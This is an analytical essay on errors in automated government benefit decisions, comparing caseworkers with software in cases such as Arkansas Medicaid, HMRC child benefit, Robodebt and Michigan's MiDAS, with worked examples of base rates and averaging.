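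### Home care in Arkansas

One Arkansas programme has most of these problems. It uses Medicaid money to pay for carers who visit disabled and elderly people at home. In a January 2017 statement, Legal Aid of Arkansas said that nursing home care could cost the state up to six times as much.

Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person received. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who joined an earlier version of the programme after moving to Arkansas in 2008. She used a wheelchair, her hands had stiffened, and she needed help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and bathe. An assessor had to turn these needs into a schedule of visits.

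In January 2016 the state began allocating hours with a scoring method called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor asked each person questions, such as whether she needed help with eating, and a computer program calculated her hours from the answers. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, the federal Medicaid agency had approved it on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Lecher adds that states were looking for new ways to contain costs as more people needed care.

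Many people immediately lost a large part of their care. An order by the federal judge D.P. Marshall mentions two of them, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. In January 2017 seven people sued in a state court, alleging that the program had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). People whose hours had gone up would have had no reason to sue, so this average cannot be applied to all of the roughly 8,000 people in the programme.

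The lawsuit also uncovered mistakes in the software. The technology news organisation The Markup (2020) reports that the contractor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Feldstein (2018) writes in *Automating Medical Mayhem* that even the officials who introduced the algorithm could not easily explain the cuts, though he is summarising a magazine article rather than court testimony.

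The main rulings concerned procedure and did not settle how much care anyone needed. In February 2017 the state court temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department's public notice had not explained what the change was or how much it mattered. This resembled Citron's complaint that new policy enters government through software before the public can debate it.

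The department responded that week with an emergency rule that would have let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018), but the state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. Two justices dissented. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have circumvented the May ruling, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

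The state could not go back to letting nurses allocate hours at their discretion, according to a federal official quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In an email filed in court, she told the state that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

In 2019 Arkansas replaced the method with a simpler one that also used an algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the earlier system, says the new one found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal. Medicaid regulations require at least ten days' notice, as the federal court noted in *Elder v. Putnam*, and benefits must continue while a person who appealed in time waits for a hearing. In December 2022 a federal appeals court allowed three people to pursue claims against state officials over inadequate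 notice and appeals, according to Health Law Weekly's *Eighth Circuit Allows Medicaid Beneficiaries’ Action Against Arkansas Officials over Benefit Reductions* (2022). Each had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022).

None of this shows that the nurses had allocated hours well. Their decisions may have varied as much as those of the Miami asylum judges, and even a perfect program would have cut hours for anyone a nurse had given too many. The failure to account for cerebral palsy is harder to defend because it was a mistake by the program's own standards. It was also a shared error, a single flaw that produces the wrong result in every case of a certain kind. A nurse who forgot about cerebral palsy would have harmed only her own patients.

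### Why no rule fits everyone

Correcting that mistake would have improved the formula, but no formula could have covered everything that affects how much care a person needs. An agency's program has to estimate need from facts that an assessor can record, such as a diagnosis, and these usually, but not always, match the person's actual need.

Suppose a rule gives 20 hours of care a week to anyone who cannot get out of bed without help. It covers a man whose wife is at home and willing to help, and leaves out a woman who can get up by herself but falls whenever she tries to cook. Lawyers would call the rule over-inclusive because it covers him and under-inclusive because it leaves her out. If the agency relaxed the rule enough to include her, it would also cover people who manage well on their own.

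It could instead add a condition about family help and another about falls. Both would improve some decisions and spoil others. For example, the man's wife might have a bad back and be unable to help him. American food stamp rules, a more extreme case, limit unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. Citron thinks a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. A simple rule fits many people badly, but adding conditions to it gives programmers more chances to make mistakes.

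Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, sees this as a reason to keep people involved. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* he discusses individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from others. An algorithm has to generalise, so giving it more facts about the woman who falls only places her in a smaller group of similar people. A person can notice something that nobody thought to list and decide that it matters. Binns accepts that individual justice may conflict with other kinds of justice, such as treating like cases alike.

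The legal scholar Aziz Huq reaches a different conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines several possible grounds for a legal right to have a human decide one's case, including a person's interest in taking part in the decision and in receiving reasons, but finds no general justification for such a right. He tentatively prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly a decision by a tool that the state has built carefully and tested for accuracy and bias.

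The Dutch grants officials are good evidence for Huq. Most knew their students and considered them individually, yet they still gave girls less because of a generalisation about sewing. Even the man who noticed the car relied on a generalisation about people who have cars. The missing road sign is better evidence for Binns, because a more accurate speed camera would not help a driver who had no way of knowing the limit.

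Bovens and Zouridis propose a compromise in which the computer decides ordinary cases and a hardship clause lets citizens ask an official to consider circumstances the program doesn't cover. This seems sensible, although the people who most need an exception may not know they can ask for one.

### Errors that an agency can repair once

Supporters of automation can accept that it moves errors and still argue that the move is an improvement. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the bail study, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. A caseworker may not know her own habits, and a supervisor who corrects them does not correct her colleagues'. An agency can read a program's rule, test it on invented claimants and correct it for everyone at once.

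Testing also reveals more about software than about caseworkers. A 2007 audit found that the Texas benefits system wrongly decided four of six food stamp test cases. If six caseworkers had each decided one of those cases, the auditors would have learned little about the rest of the staff. But a program that gets one case wrong will normally get every identical case wrong, so even six tests were enough to reveal serious problems.

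The Colorado case also gives this argument some support. Citron could describe the incorrect rules in detail because the state issued notes when its programmers corrected them, and these notes often recorded what each rule had done. Nobody could have compiled a similar list of errors by the Boston housing staff who lost applicants' files. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them.

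This is a strong reply when the error is in code that someone can read. But in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, programmers had added to old software for so many years that even technical experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest. Zouridis and colleagues also found that staff sometimes could not delete a wrong decision that the system had stored as a code, and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate. A threshold that is too strict, or a fraud model trained on biased records, may pass every test of whether the program does what its designers intended.

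An agency also has to be willing to fix an error. In May 2005 the *Denver Post* reported that Colorado's system did not account for the right of some women with breast or cervical cancer to keep their Medicaid. The programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007.

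## The case that the surrounding institution determines the result

People who hold the institutional view think Colorado's delay in correcting its Medicaid rule reveals more than the faulty rule itself. They argue that results depend on whether an agency has enough experienced staff, checks its decisions, respects the law and rewards people for getting cases right, and that automation by itself neither cures error nor causes it. In their view, a careful agency can use imperfect software without doing much harm, but a careless agency will hurt people even if its software is good or it uses none.

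### Australia before Robodebt

Robodebt made Australia a standard example of the dangers of automation, but a chapter in *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) gives a more favourable account of the software that came before it. Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, had long used computers to support its staff. The chapter credits this early digitisation with large gains in efficiency and with providing "guide-rails" against the worst mistakes while the agency lost many staff, including experienced ones. For example, a program that requires an answer before continuing could make a new official who has never learned how the rules treat couples less likely to forget to ask about a partner.

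The chapter concludes that "automation as such has not been the issue". It blames Robodebt on a rush towards digital services and on failures of governance, design, ethics and law. It contrasts the scheme with a Swedish student welfare programme, in which officials explained their income calculations and let students correct wrong information immediately.

The claim about guide-rails is an expert's judgement, given without figures. The early software also had serious faults. It printed debt calculations as pages of acronyms and arithmetic that few claimants could follow. Internal reviewers, short of time, concentrated on basic questions such as whether the claimant had a partner, and often missed less obvious typing errors. Members of the independent tribunal had the skill to work through the same pages, but they saw only a tiny share of the cases. How useful a printout was therefore depended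 heavily on who read it, which is roughly what we would expect if the institutional view is right.

### Four Danish systems

In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) looked for this kind of dependence in Denmark by studying the software behind sickness benefits, help for people returning to work after long illness, farm subsidies and property valuations for tax. They interviewed managers and caseworkers, read internal documents and watched officials use the systems. Their standard was good administration, a legal and ethical ideal that includes giving accurate reasons, treating like cases alike and taking care over each decision.

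The sickness benefit and property systems make the sharpest contrast, although each made 70% to 80% of its decisions without an official. The two municipalities that ran the sickness benefit system had a few simple controls, such as a block on clearly excessive payments, but neither they nor their supplier had considered how to keep checking whether the system's decisions were right. They were surprised when journalists, regulators and the ombudsman asked about this. One known danger was that the system used salary data from the tax authority, which sometimes changed its categories without clear warning, so figures arrived wrong or not at all.

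The property agency planned to compare every valuation with others in the same district before making it final, and had a separate unit to reassess any that seemed inconsistent. The agency took on this expense because an earlier scandal had exposed large differences between the valuations of neighbouring homes.

The farm subsidy agency let farmers catch mistakes themselves. Its software examined satellite images to check whether farmers were growing the crops they had promised, and a phone app marked each field green, yellow or red. A farmer with a red field could send in more evidence before the agency made a decision.

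Managers were often unsure of their duties. One head of department, who was struggling to oversee decisions that the software made alone, asked the interviewer, "Do you [actually] have to?" Roehl and Crompvoets found that each effect of automation they identified could support or undermine good administration, depending on how the agency managed it.

This is good evidence about how agencies behave, but it doesn't show that the more careful ones made fewer mistakes. The study reports no error rates, and the four systems did different jobs. The property and sickness benefit systems were also still being introduced, so there had been little time for the elaborate checks on valuations to fail.

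### Flight records and child benefit

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but a parent may have no contact with HMRC between her child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes HMRC's attempt to find these families using travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

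The records came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before departure. Home Office analysts matched them against a list of claimants and picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived. The records included people who had cancelled their trips, and the matching used only flights, so it missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train.

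Suppose Maya, the school kitchen worker, flies to Spain for a week and takes the ferry back. The records show her leaving but not returning. But her employer reports her wages to HMRC every month, so an official who checked those reports would see that she was still working in Britain. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff made this check before HMRC contacted anyone.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, staff no longer made the employment check first. One written answer from the government to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, said that the check had been "inadvertently omitted", while another, published by UK Parliament (2025), said that HMRC had excluded it "in order to streamline the process". The auditors' account shows that staff acted deliberately. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance officers, but they were not available in time. It considered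 the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so at a workshop in May 2025 the team moved the check to the end of the process.

The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that a parent would come under suspicion for a trip she took before her child was born. Another change was a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC sent to people after trips to most European countries and had not tested on anyone.

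As in the pilot, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It did this partly because it expected that losing the money would prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided on each suspension. HMRC realised in mid-October, as calls from claimants rose, that it needed to act, yet in the week beginning 20 October its staff opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most in any week.

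Nobody outside the team was in a good position to stop this. HMRC had not put a senior official in charge of the scheme. A cross-government board approved the wider use of the travel data in July 2025, two months after the workshop, but its remit covered data sharing, not what HMRC did to claimants afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board that it had moved the employment check. HMRC tracked how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but it had no direct measure of how claimants were faring and had to rely on calls, press reports and members of Parliament for that information.

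Once HMRC understood the problem, it acted within two to four weeks. It stopped opening enquiries, trained the temporary staff to make a simpler employment check, and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm by phone that they still lived in the country.

### How many families were entitled

In January 2026 John-Paul Marks, chief executive of the tax authority HMRC, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants had turned out to be eligible. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (Treasury Committee, 2026), gives this as 71%, though it is closer to 72%. The Guardian reported this under the headline *HMRC admits 71% error rate in child benefit fraud crackdown* (O'Carroll, 2026).

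That number was wrong. HMRC later found that it had counted some people whose cases it had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a September letter, Marks (2026) put the number of eligible claimants at the end of December at 12,800, not 17,048. By late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, finding 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible. The best current figure for families who lost payments despite being entitled is therefore 61% of closed cases.

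The Guardian also reported that just under 5% of the claimants had been fraudulent, a figure that was an even less reliable guide to the final result. Eligible parents had a strong reason to reply quickly, so HMRC closed their cases first. Mostly in January and February, it ended payments to people who never replied and counted them as ineligible. Many had presumably emigrated, but a parent who overlooked the letter would also be counted as ineligible.

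The pilot figures changed too. HMRC originally counted 933 of the pilot's 3,656 suspended claimants as eligible, and the government relied on that figure when it told Parliament that most of the later suspensions were probably correct. By 2026 the count had risen to 1,411.

### What the missing check explains

The pilot and the rollout used the same kind of travel data with different safeguards, so comparing them is a rough test of the institutional view. If the view is right, similar software should produce different error rates when the checks around it change. The figures below are from the National Audit Office, as of April 2026. Percentages are of the people whose payments HMRC suspended.

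| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the employment check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Eligible | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The share of suspensions that were of eligible families rose from 39% to 59%, as the view predicts. Of the 14,156 eligible claimants suspended in the rollout, the late employment check cleared 5,327. If staff had made that check before suspending payments, HMRC would have suspended 18,467 people, of whom 8,829, or 48%, were eligible. The lateness of the check therefore accounts for a little over half of the rise.

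Skipping the employment check does not account for most of the harm. About 8,800 eligible families would have lost their payments even with the check, although Marks replied "Indeed" when the committee's chair suggested at the January hearing that HMRC would not have made these errors if it had checked employment first. The check can't clear parents who are self-employed or looking after children full-time, because no employer reports wages for them. Even in the pilot, where experienced staff made every check, nearly two in five suspensions affected people who were entitled to the money.

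The remaining difference between the pilot and the rollout is harder to interpret. The longer search period may have produced worse matches. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which made the check easier to pass. If so, some of the additional "eligible" claimants in the rollout would have failed the pilot's stricter test, and the gap in the quality of the travel matches is smaller than it looks. Claimants also got the benefit of the doubt under the simpler employment check. When an agency changes its safeguards, it may also change how it counts errors, which makes before-and-after comparisons like this one less reliable.

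HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the employment check back in its original place, more travel data and shorter forms. It now gives people a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed roughly 650 cases and found the claimant ineligible in almost half of them. That share may well rise, because most of the nearly 4,100 enquiries HMRC had opened were still open, and eligible people's cases tended to close first last time.

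Giving families a month's notice may matter more than any improvement in accuracy. Even if about half the enquiries still go to eligible families, a family that answers in time only has to fill in a form, whereas in the autumn of 2025 the same mistake stopped its payments. This is probably the best evidence in the case for the institutional view, because HMRC could make the change without changing the travel records or the way analysts matched them.

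### How contractors are paid

An agency can also encourage mistakes through the way it pays for work. Australia uses a statistical tool, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to estimate who is likely to remain unemployed for a long time. The score placed each person in a stream, which determined how much the government paid the private company responsible for helping them find work. According to the chapter in *Automated States*, this encouraged companies to neglect people with complicated problems and concentrate on those who needed little help. A more accurate score would not have removed this incentive. The government has since loosened the link between a person's score, the help offered and the payment.

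In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Private companies use artificial intelligence and other software to help review whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments that it considers prone to overuse, including a type of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, announced the trial, it said each company would receive a share of the spending its reviews prevented, adjusted for the quality of its work. This gives the companies a financial reason to favour refusals, though the agency also said that licensed clinicians would make any decision to refuse a request.

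Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 10% of whatever it saves. Refusing an $8,000 operation earns it $800, and approving the operation earns nothing. The company then has a reason to prefer a strict threshold even if its software is excellent and its staff are honest. The quality adjustment and the clinicians are supposed to counteract this, but the clinicians' employer earns more when they refuse.

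### Whether the view could be wrong

The institutional view is easy to defend after the fact. When a system goes wrong, supporters of the view can point to a missing check, and if the agency made every check they can think of, they can say it should have made another. They can also count the choice of data and the wording of the rules as institutional decisions. The view can then explain any result, including the coding errors Citron found in Colorado, and critics of automation would not dispute it.

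A testable version of this claim has to keep the software and data fixed, name a safeguard in advance, and predict which errors it will prevent. Few of the comparisons above meet that standard. Arkansas and Virginia both had to electronically verify the hours of carers paid by Medicaid. Arkansas chose an inflexible app that could report a breach when a carer left the property on an errand, whereas Virginia used its power to exempt people who arranged their own care. The two states differed in how much care their institutions took, but they also made different choices about the technology, and the chapter that describes them doesn't compare their error rates. HMRC's employment check comes much closer to a proper test, and the claim passed, although the effect was smaller than Marks implied.

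The travel data also contained an error that better staffing would not have removed. Some people in Northern Ireland fly out from Belfast, land in Dublin on the way home and cross the border by road, so flight records do not show that they have returned. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744, or 90%, were eligible. The pilot had included only about 140 people from Northern Ireland, and HMRC told the Treasury Committee that this may have been too few to reveal the pattern. An employment check would have cleared some of these families. HMRC eventually decided to stop using the records for claimants who travelled through Ireland.

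## Whether automated errors are fewer or only more alike

HMRC's flight records repeatedly misled it in the same way about Northern Irish parents who came home through Dublin. Officials deciding those cases one by one would have made mistakes too, but probably not the same one each time. Software is prone to repeating an error across many cases. Defenders and critics of automation can both be right, because a program can make fewer mistakes than caseworkers overall but many more about one group.

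Suppose caseworkers decide 1,000,000 cases and get 5% wrong, with the mistakes scattered evenly. A program replaces them and gets every case right except for one group of 10,000, say people with two employers, whose cases it always gets wrong.

| | Caseworkers' errors | Program's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people with two employers | 500 | 10,000 |
| 990,000 others | 49,500 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50,000 | 10,000 |

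If a program replaces caseworkers and cuts the error rate across a million applicants from 5% to 1%, it removes four-fifths of the errors. An applicant who knows only that she is one of the million should therefore prefer the program. But if the program makes an error in every case where the applicant has two jobs, those applicants should prefer almost any caseworker, because the program raises their risk from 5% to 100%.

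The difference grows when the agency decides the same person's case repeatedly. If a different caseworker recalculates an award each month, a claimant can expect a wrong award about once every 20 months. Under the program, someone with two jobs gets a wrong award every month. Many households can borrow enough to get through one bad month, but few can do so for a year.

This example makes automation look better because the affected group is so small. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the rule was unreliable for nearly everyone who had earned money while on benefits.

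### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian working-age benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, and employers separately report wages to the tax office, often as a single annual total. The two records can disagree even if both are correct, since one covers a fortnight and the other may cover a year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the government came to treat such disagreements as debts. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two records for years. Staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted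 the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay records. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes officers asking employers for dated figures to find out when the person had earned the money.

Robodebt dropped this step. After pilots in 2015, the department launched the full online version in September 2016. It sent the recipient a letter stating what her employer had reported and asked her to explain the discrepancy online. If she agreed with the employer's total, could not disprove it, or did not reply, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. Many people agreed because the total was correct and nobody had warned them how the program would use it.

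Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then draws benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

The yearly total is right, but averaging has put A$13,000 of income into a period when she had none. It has also taken A$13,000 out of the months when she was working, but this does not reduce her debt because she was not claiming then.

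The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that she received A$600 a fortnight, could earn A$100 before her benefit was reduced, and lost 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Averaged earnings of A$1,000 would reduce each payment by A$450, so the program would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$5,850, even though it had paid her the right amount every time. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435.

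Deanna Amato's case was similar. She worked full-time for the first half of a tax year, then left to study and claimed a student benefit. Robodebt averaged her wages over the whole year. She brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

Her pattern of earnings was common. An analysis written for the Royal Commission and summarised in Austaxpolicy covered people with some income while receiving benefits between 2010 and 2019. Fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had stable earnings over a tax year. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average. Averaging needs steady earnings, so it was a poor choice for casual workers and students. It was probably a little less inaccurate in practice than these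 figures suggest, because employers sometimes reported earnings for periods shorter than a year.

### A rule that staff had applied too

The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so someone who earns little in one fortnight gets help in that fortnight. To claim money back, Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight. A yearly average cannot show that, as the commentator Townsend explains in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The scheme instead made recipients prove they owed nothing.

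Many could not do so. The reviews went back as far as five years, but the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some former recipients had moved and never saw the letter. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 99,404 people had averaged debts, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

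Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper sent to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a proposal for the Cabinet that did not mention averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change, and the Cabinet approved it.

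Defenders of automation can point out that the program did what its designers wanted. In a version the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures to raise debts when people did not respond. The central error was therefore in the rule, and replacing the software with caseworkers would not have corrected it. The online system added lesser faults, such as deleting income that people had declared and counting earnings twice when an employer's name did not match.

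Automation reduced the work needed to apply a bad rule. Staff could investigate 20,000 files a year, but the online system sent out 20,000 letters a week. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, which would have taken staff more than four decades to investigate at the old rate. Before Robodebt, officers seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default for anyone who did not reply.

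### Repayments and settlements

The scheme ran until November 2019. According to federal judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is an average claim of roughly A$4,100 per person.

These figures count unlawful debts, including those of some people who did owe money. When the department recalculated some debts by another method, it found that some people owed at least as much as it had taken from them. The settlement puts them in a separate category. The figure of 433,000 therefore overstates the number of people who had been paid correctly, by an amount that cannot be worked out from the total alone.

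In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement, which the court approved in 2021, provided about A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50.

The Royal Commission then made public many documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new allegation, that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action sought to appeal the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a second one, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal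 and administrative costs.

People from whom the government recovered more than they owed can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone who suffered more serious harm can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Another category covers people who became ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach notes many documented cases of deaths connected with the debts.

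About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily (2026), fewer than a third of the number who had received averaged debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual payments. By then, some of the disputed benefit payments will be more than 15 years old.

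News reports often put the total cost of Robodebt at A$2.4 billion. The breakdown in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* includes all A$1.76 billion of cancelled and refunded debts, though the government never collected about A$1 billion of that. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion. Even the lower figure is a very poor result for a package of measures that the government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

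### Michigan's fraud findings

Robodebt mostly produced accusations that people owed money, while the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) produced accusations of fraud. MiDAS processed claims for unemployment benefit, and according to Bridge Michigan, its designers meant it to operate without human oversight.

Responding to an audit of later claims, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described how MiDAS worked. If the agency received conflicting information about an important fact, MiDAS could stop payments, record an overpayment and add fraud penalties. It also sent the claimant a questionnaire, which was supposed to resolve the conflict and address whether she had misled the agency on purpose.

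Suppose a claimant says that her job ended on the 3rd of the month and her employer says the 10th. The records do not show which of them is wrong, or that either of them lied. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to infer from two dates. A caseworker could phone them both, and would often find that the employer had entered the date of the last pay cheque.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found the system wrong in 93% of them.

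The 93% figure is the share of re-examined fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong. If Michigan had handled a million claims in that period (an invented figure), 50,000 false findings would have affected only 5% of them, the same error rate as the imaginary caseworkers above. The 93% figure also does not measure how much real fraud the system missed.

If the cases the state re-examined were typical, 93% of all 53,633 cases, or just under 50,000, were false findings. Bridge Michigan reports that the system accused 40,000 people with valid claims of receiving improper payments, a figure that may differ partly because it counts people rather than cases. When the result of the re-examination came out, Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of all the automated findings. Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and has since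 replaced the system, according to Michigan Advance.

### Why most flags for a rare offence are wrong

A fraud score that catches most fraud can still flag mostly honest people. In the invented example, 86% of the people flagged were innocent. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are fraudulent.

The Detroit Free Press has reported that imposter fraud and intentional misrepresentation accounted for 2.01% of Michigan cases at one time and 0.57% after the agency's efforts against fraud. Suppose the agency runs 100,000 claims through a detector that catches 95% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

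| | Fraud rate 2.01% | Fraud rate 0.57% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 2,010 | 570 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,910 | 542 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,900 | 4,972 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 72% | 90% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but if an agency succeeds in deterring fraud and changes nothing else, a larger share of the people it accuses will be innocent. For even half the flags to be correct at the lower fraud rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 180 honest claimants.

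At that rate, a detector that caught 95% of fraud and cleared nearly 93% of honest people would produce a list of suspects of whom 93% were honest. So the figure from the Michigan review does not prove that MiDAS was worse than guessing, though the system's method gives little reason to think it was good. The fraud rates also come from a later period than the review. The more serious mistake was treating a flag as a finding of fraud. If nine flags in ten are wrong, an agency can reasonably use them to decide whom to telephone, but it cannot reasonably punish people on the basis of a flag alone.

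Robodebt had a similar problem with overpayments. Compliance officers had already worked through the 20,000 or so strongest cases for each year, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money owed. The several hundred thousand weaker cases that Robodebt added involved people who were less likely to have been overpaid. The planners seem to have assumed that these cases would be as productive as the ones staff had chosen.

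### When repetition exposes an error

Mullainathan's argument that software is easier to fix than people depends on somebody noticing the error. Repeated errors are easier to notice in some ways. One test on an invented claimant can be enough to reveal the error, and errors that look unrelated in separate files can form an obvious pattern when someone compares them. In the opening example, an auditor who checks 2,000 of the program's decisions should find about 20 errors, all involving second jobs. The same check on the caseworkers' decisions would find about 100 errors with nothing in common.

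A smaller check could easily mislead her. If she looks at only 100 of the program's decisions, there is a 37% chance that she will find no errors. If she finds one, she will report an error rate of about 1%, which looks much better than the caseworkers' 5%. The usual way to measure noise, asking several people to decide the same file, wouldn't help either, because the program always gives the same file the same decision.

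Complaints are also a weak signal, because each person sees only her own case. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 people with two jobs appeal, and their 200 cases go to 50 tribunal members. Each member would see about four, spread over a year among hundreds of other cases. A member might correct all four without learning that there were 196 more, or that 9,800 people had not appealed.

Robodebt's design made the pattern harder for claimants to see. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so someone with a wrong debt could easily think she had made a mistake years earlier. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases, but the government kept the scheme going. Three later recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would each let someone see many cases at once. They were that officials pass significant tribunal rulings to senior staff, that the tribunal's successor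 publish important decisions on benefits, and that agencies release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

The error became visible, however, only because the rollout hurt so many people so quickly. The department went from a trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by December newspapers and social media were full of cases of demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister that month and identified averaging as the cause. If the department had sent a few hundred letters a week, the same error might have stayed hidden for years.

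The government also took nearly three more years to stop. About 99,000 people in the online system had averaged debts by late January 2017, so most of the 433,000 were probably affected after the problem became public.

### Deciding the same cases both ways

To find out whether a program is better than caseworkers, an agency would have to give both the same cases. It could take a random sample of old claims and add extra claims from small groups, such as people with two employers, so that each group has enough cases for a useful comparison. Several caseworkers would decide each claim without seeing the program's answer. A panel with more time and better evidence, including dated payslips, would then determine the right result without knowing who had decided what.

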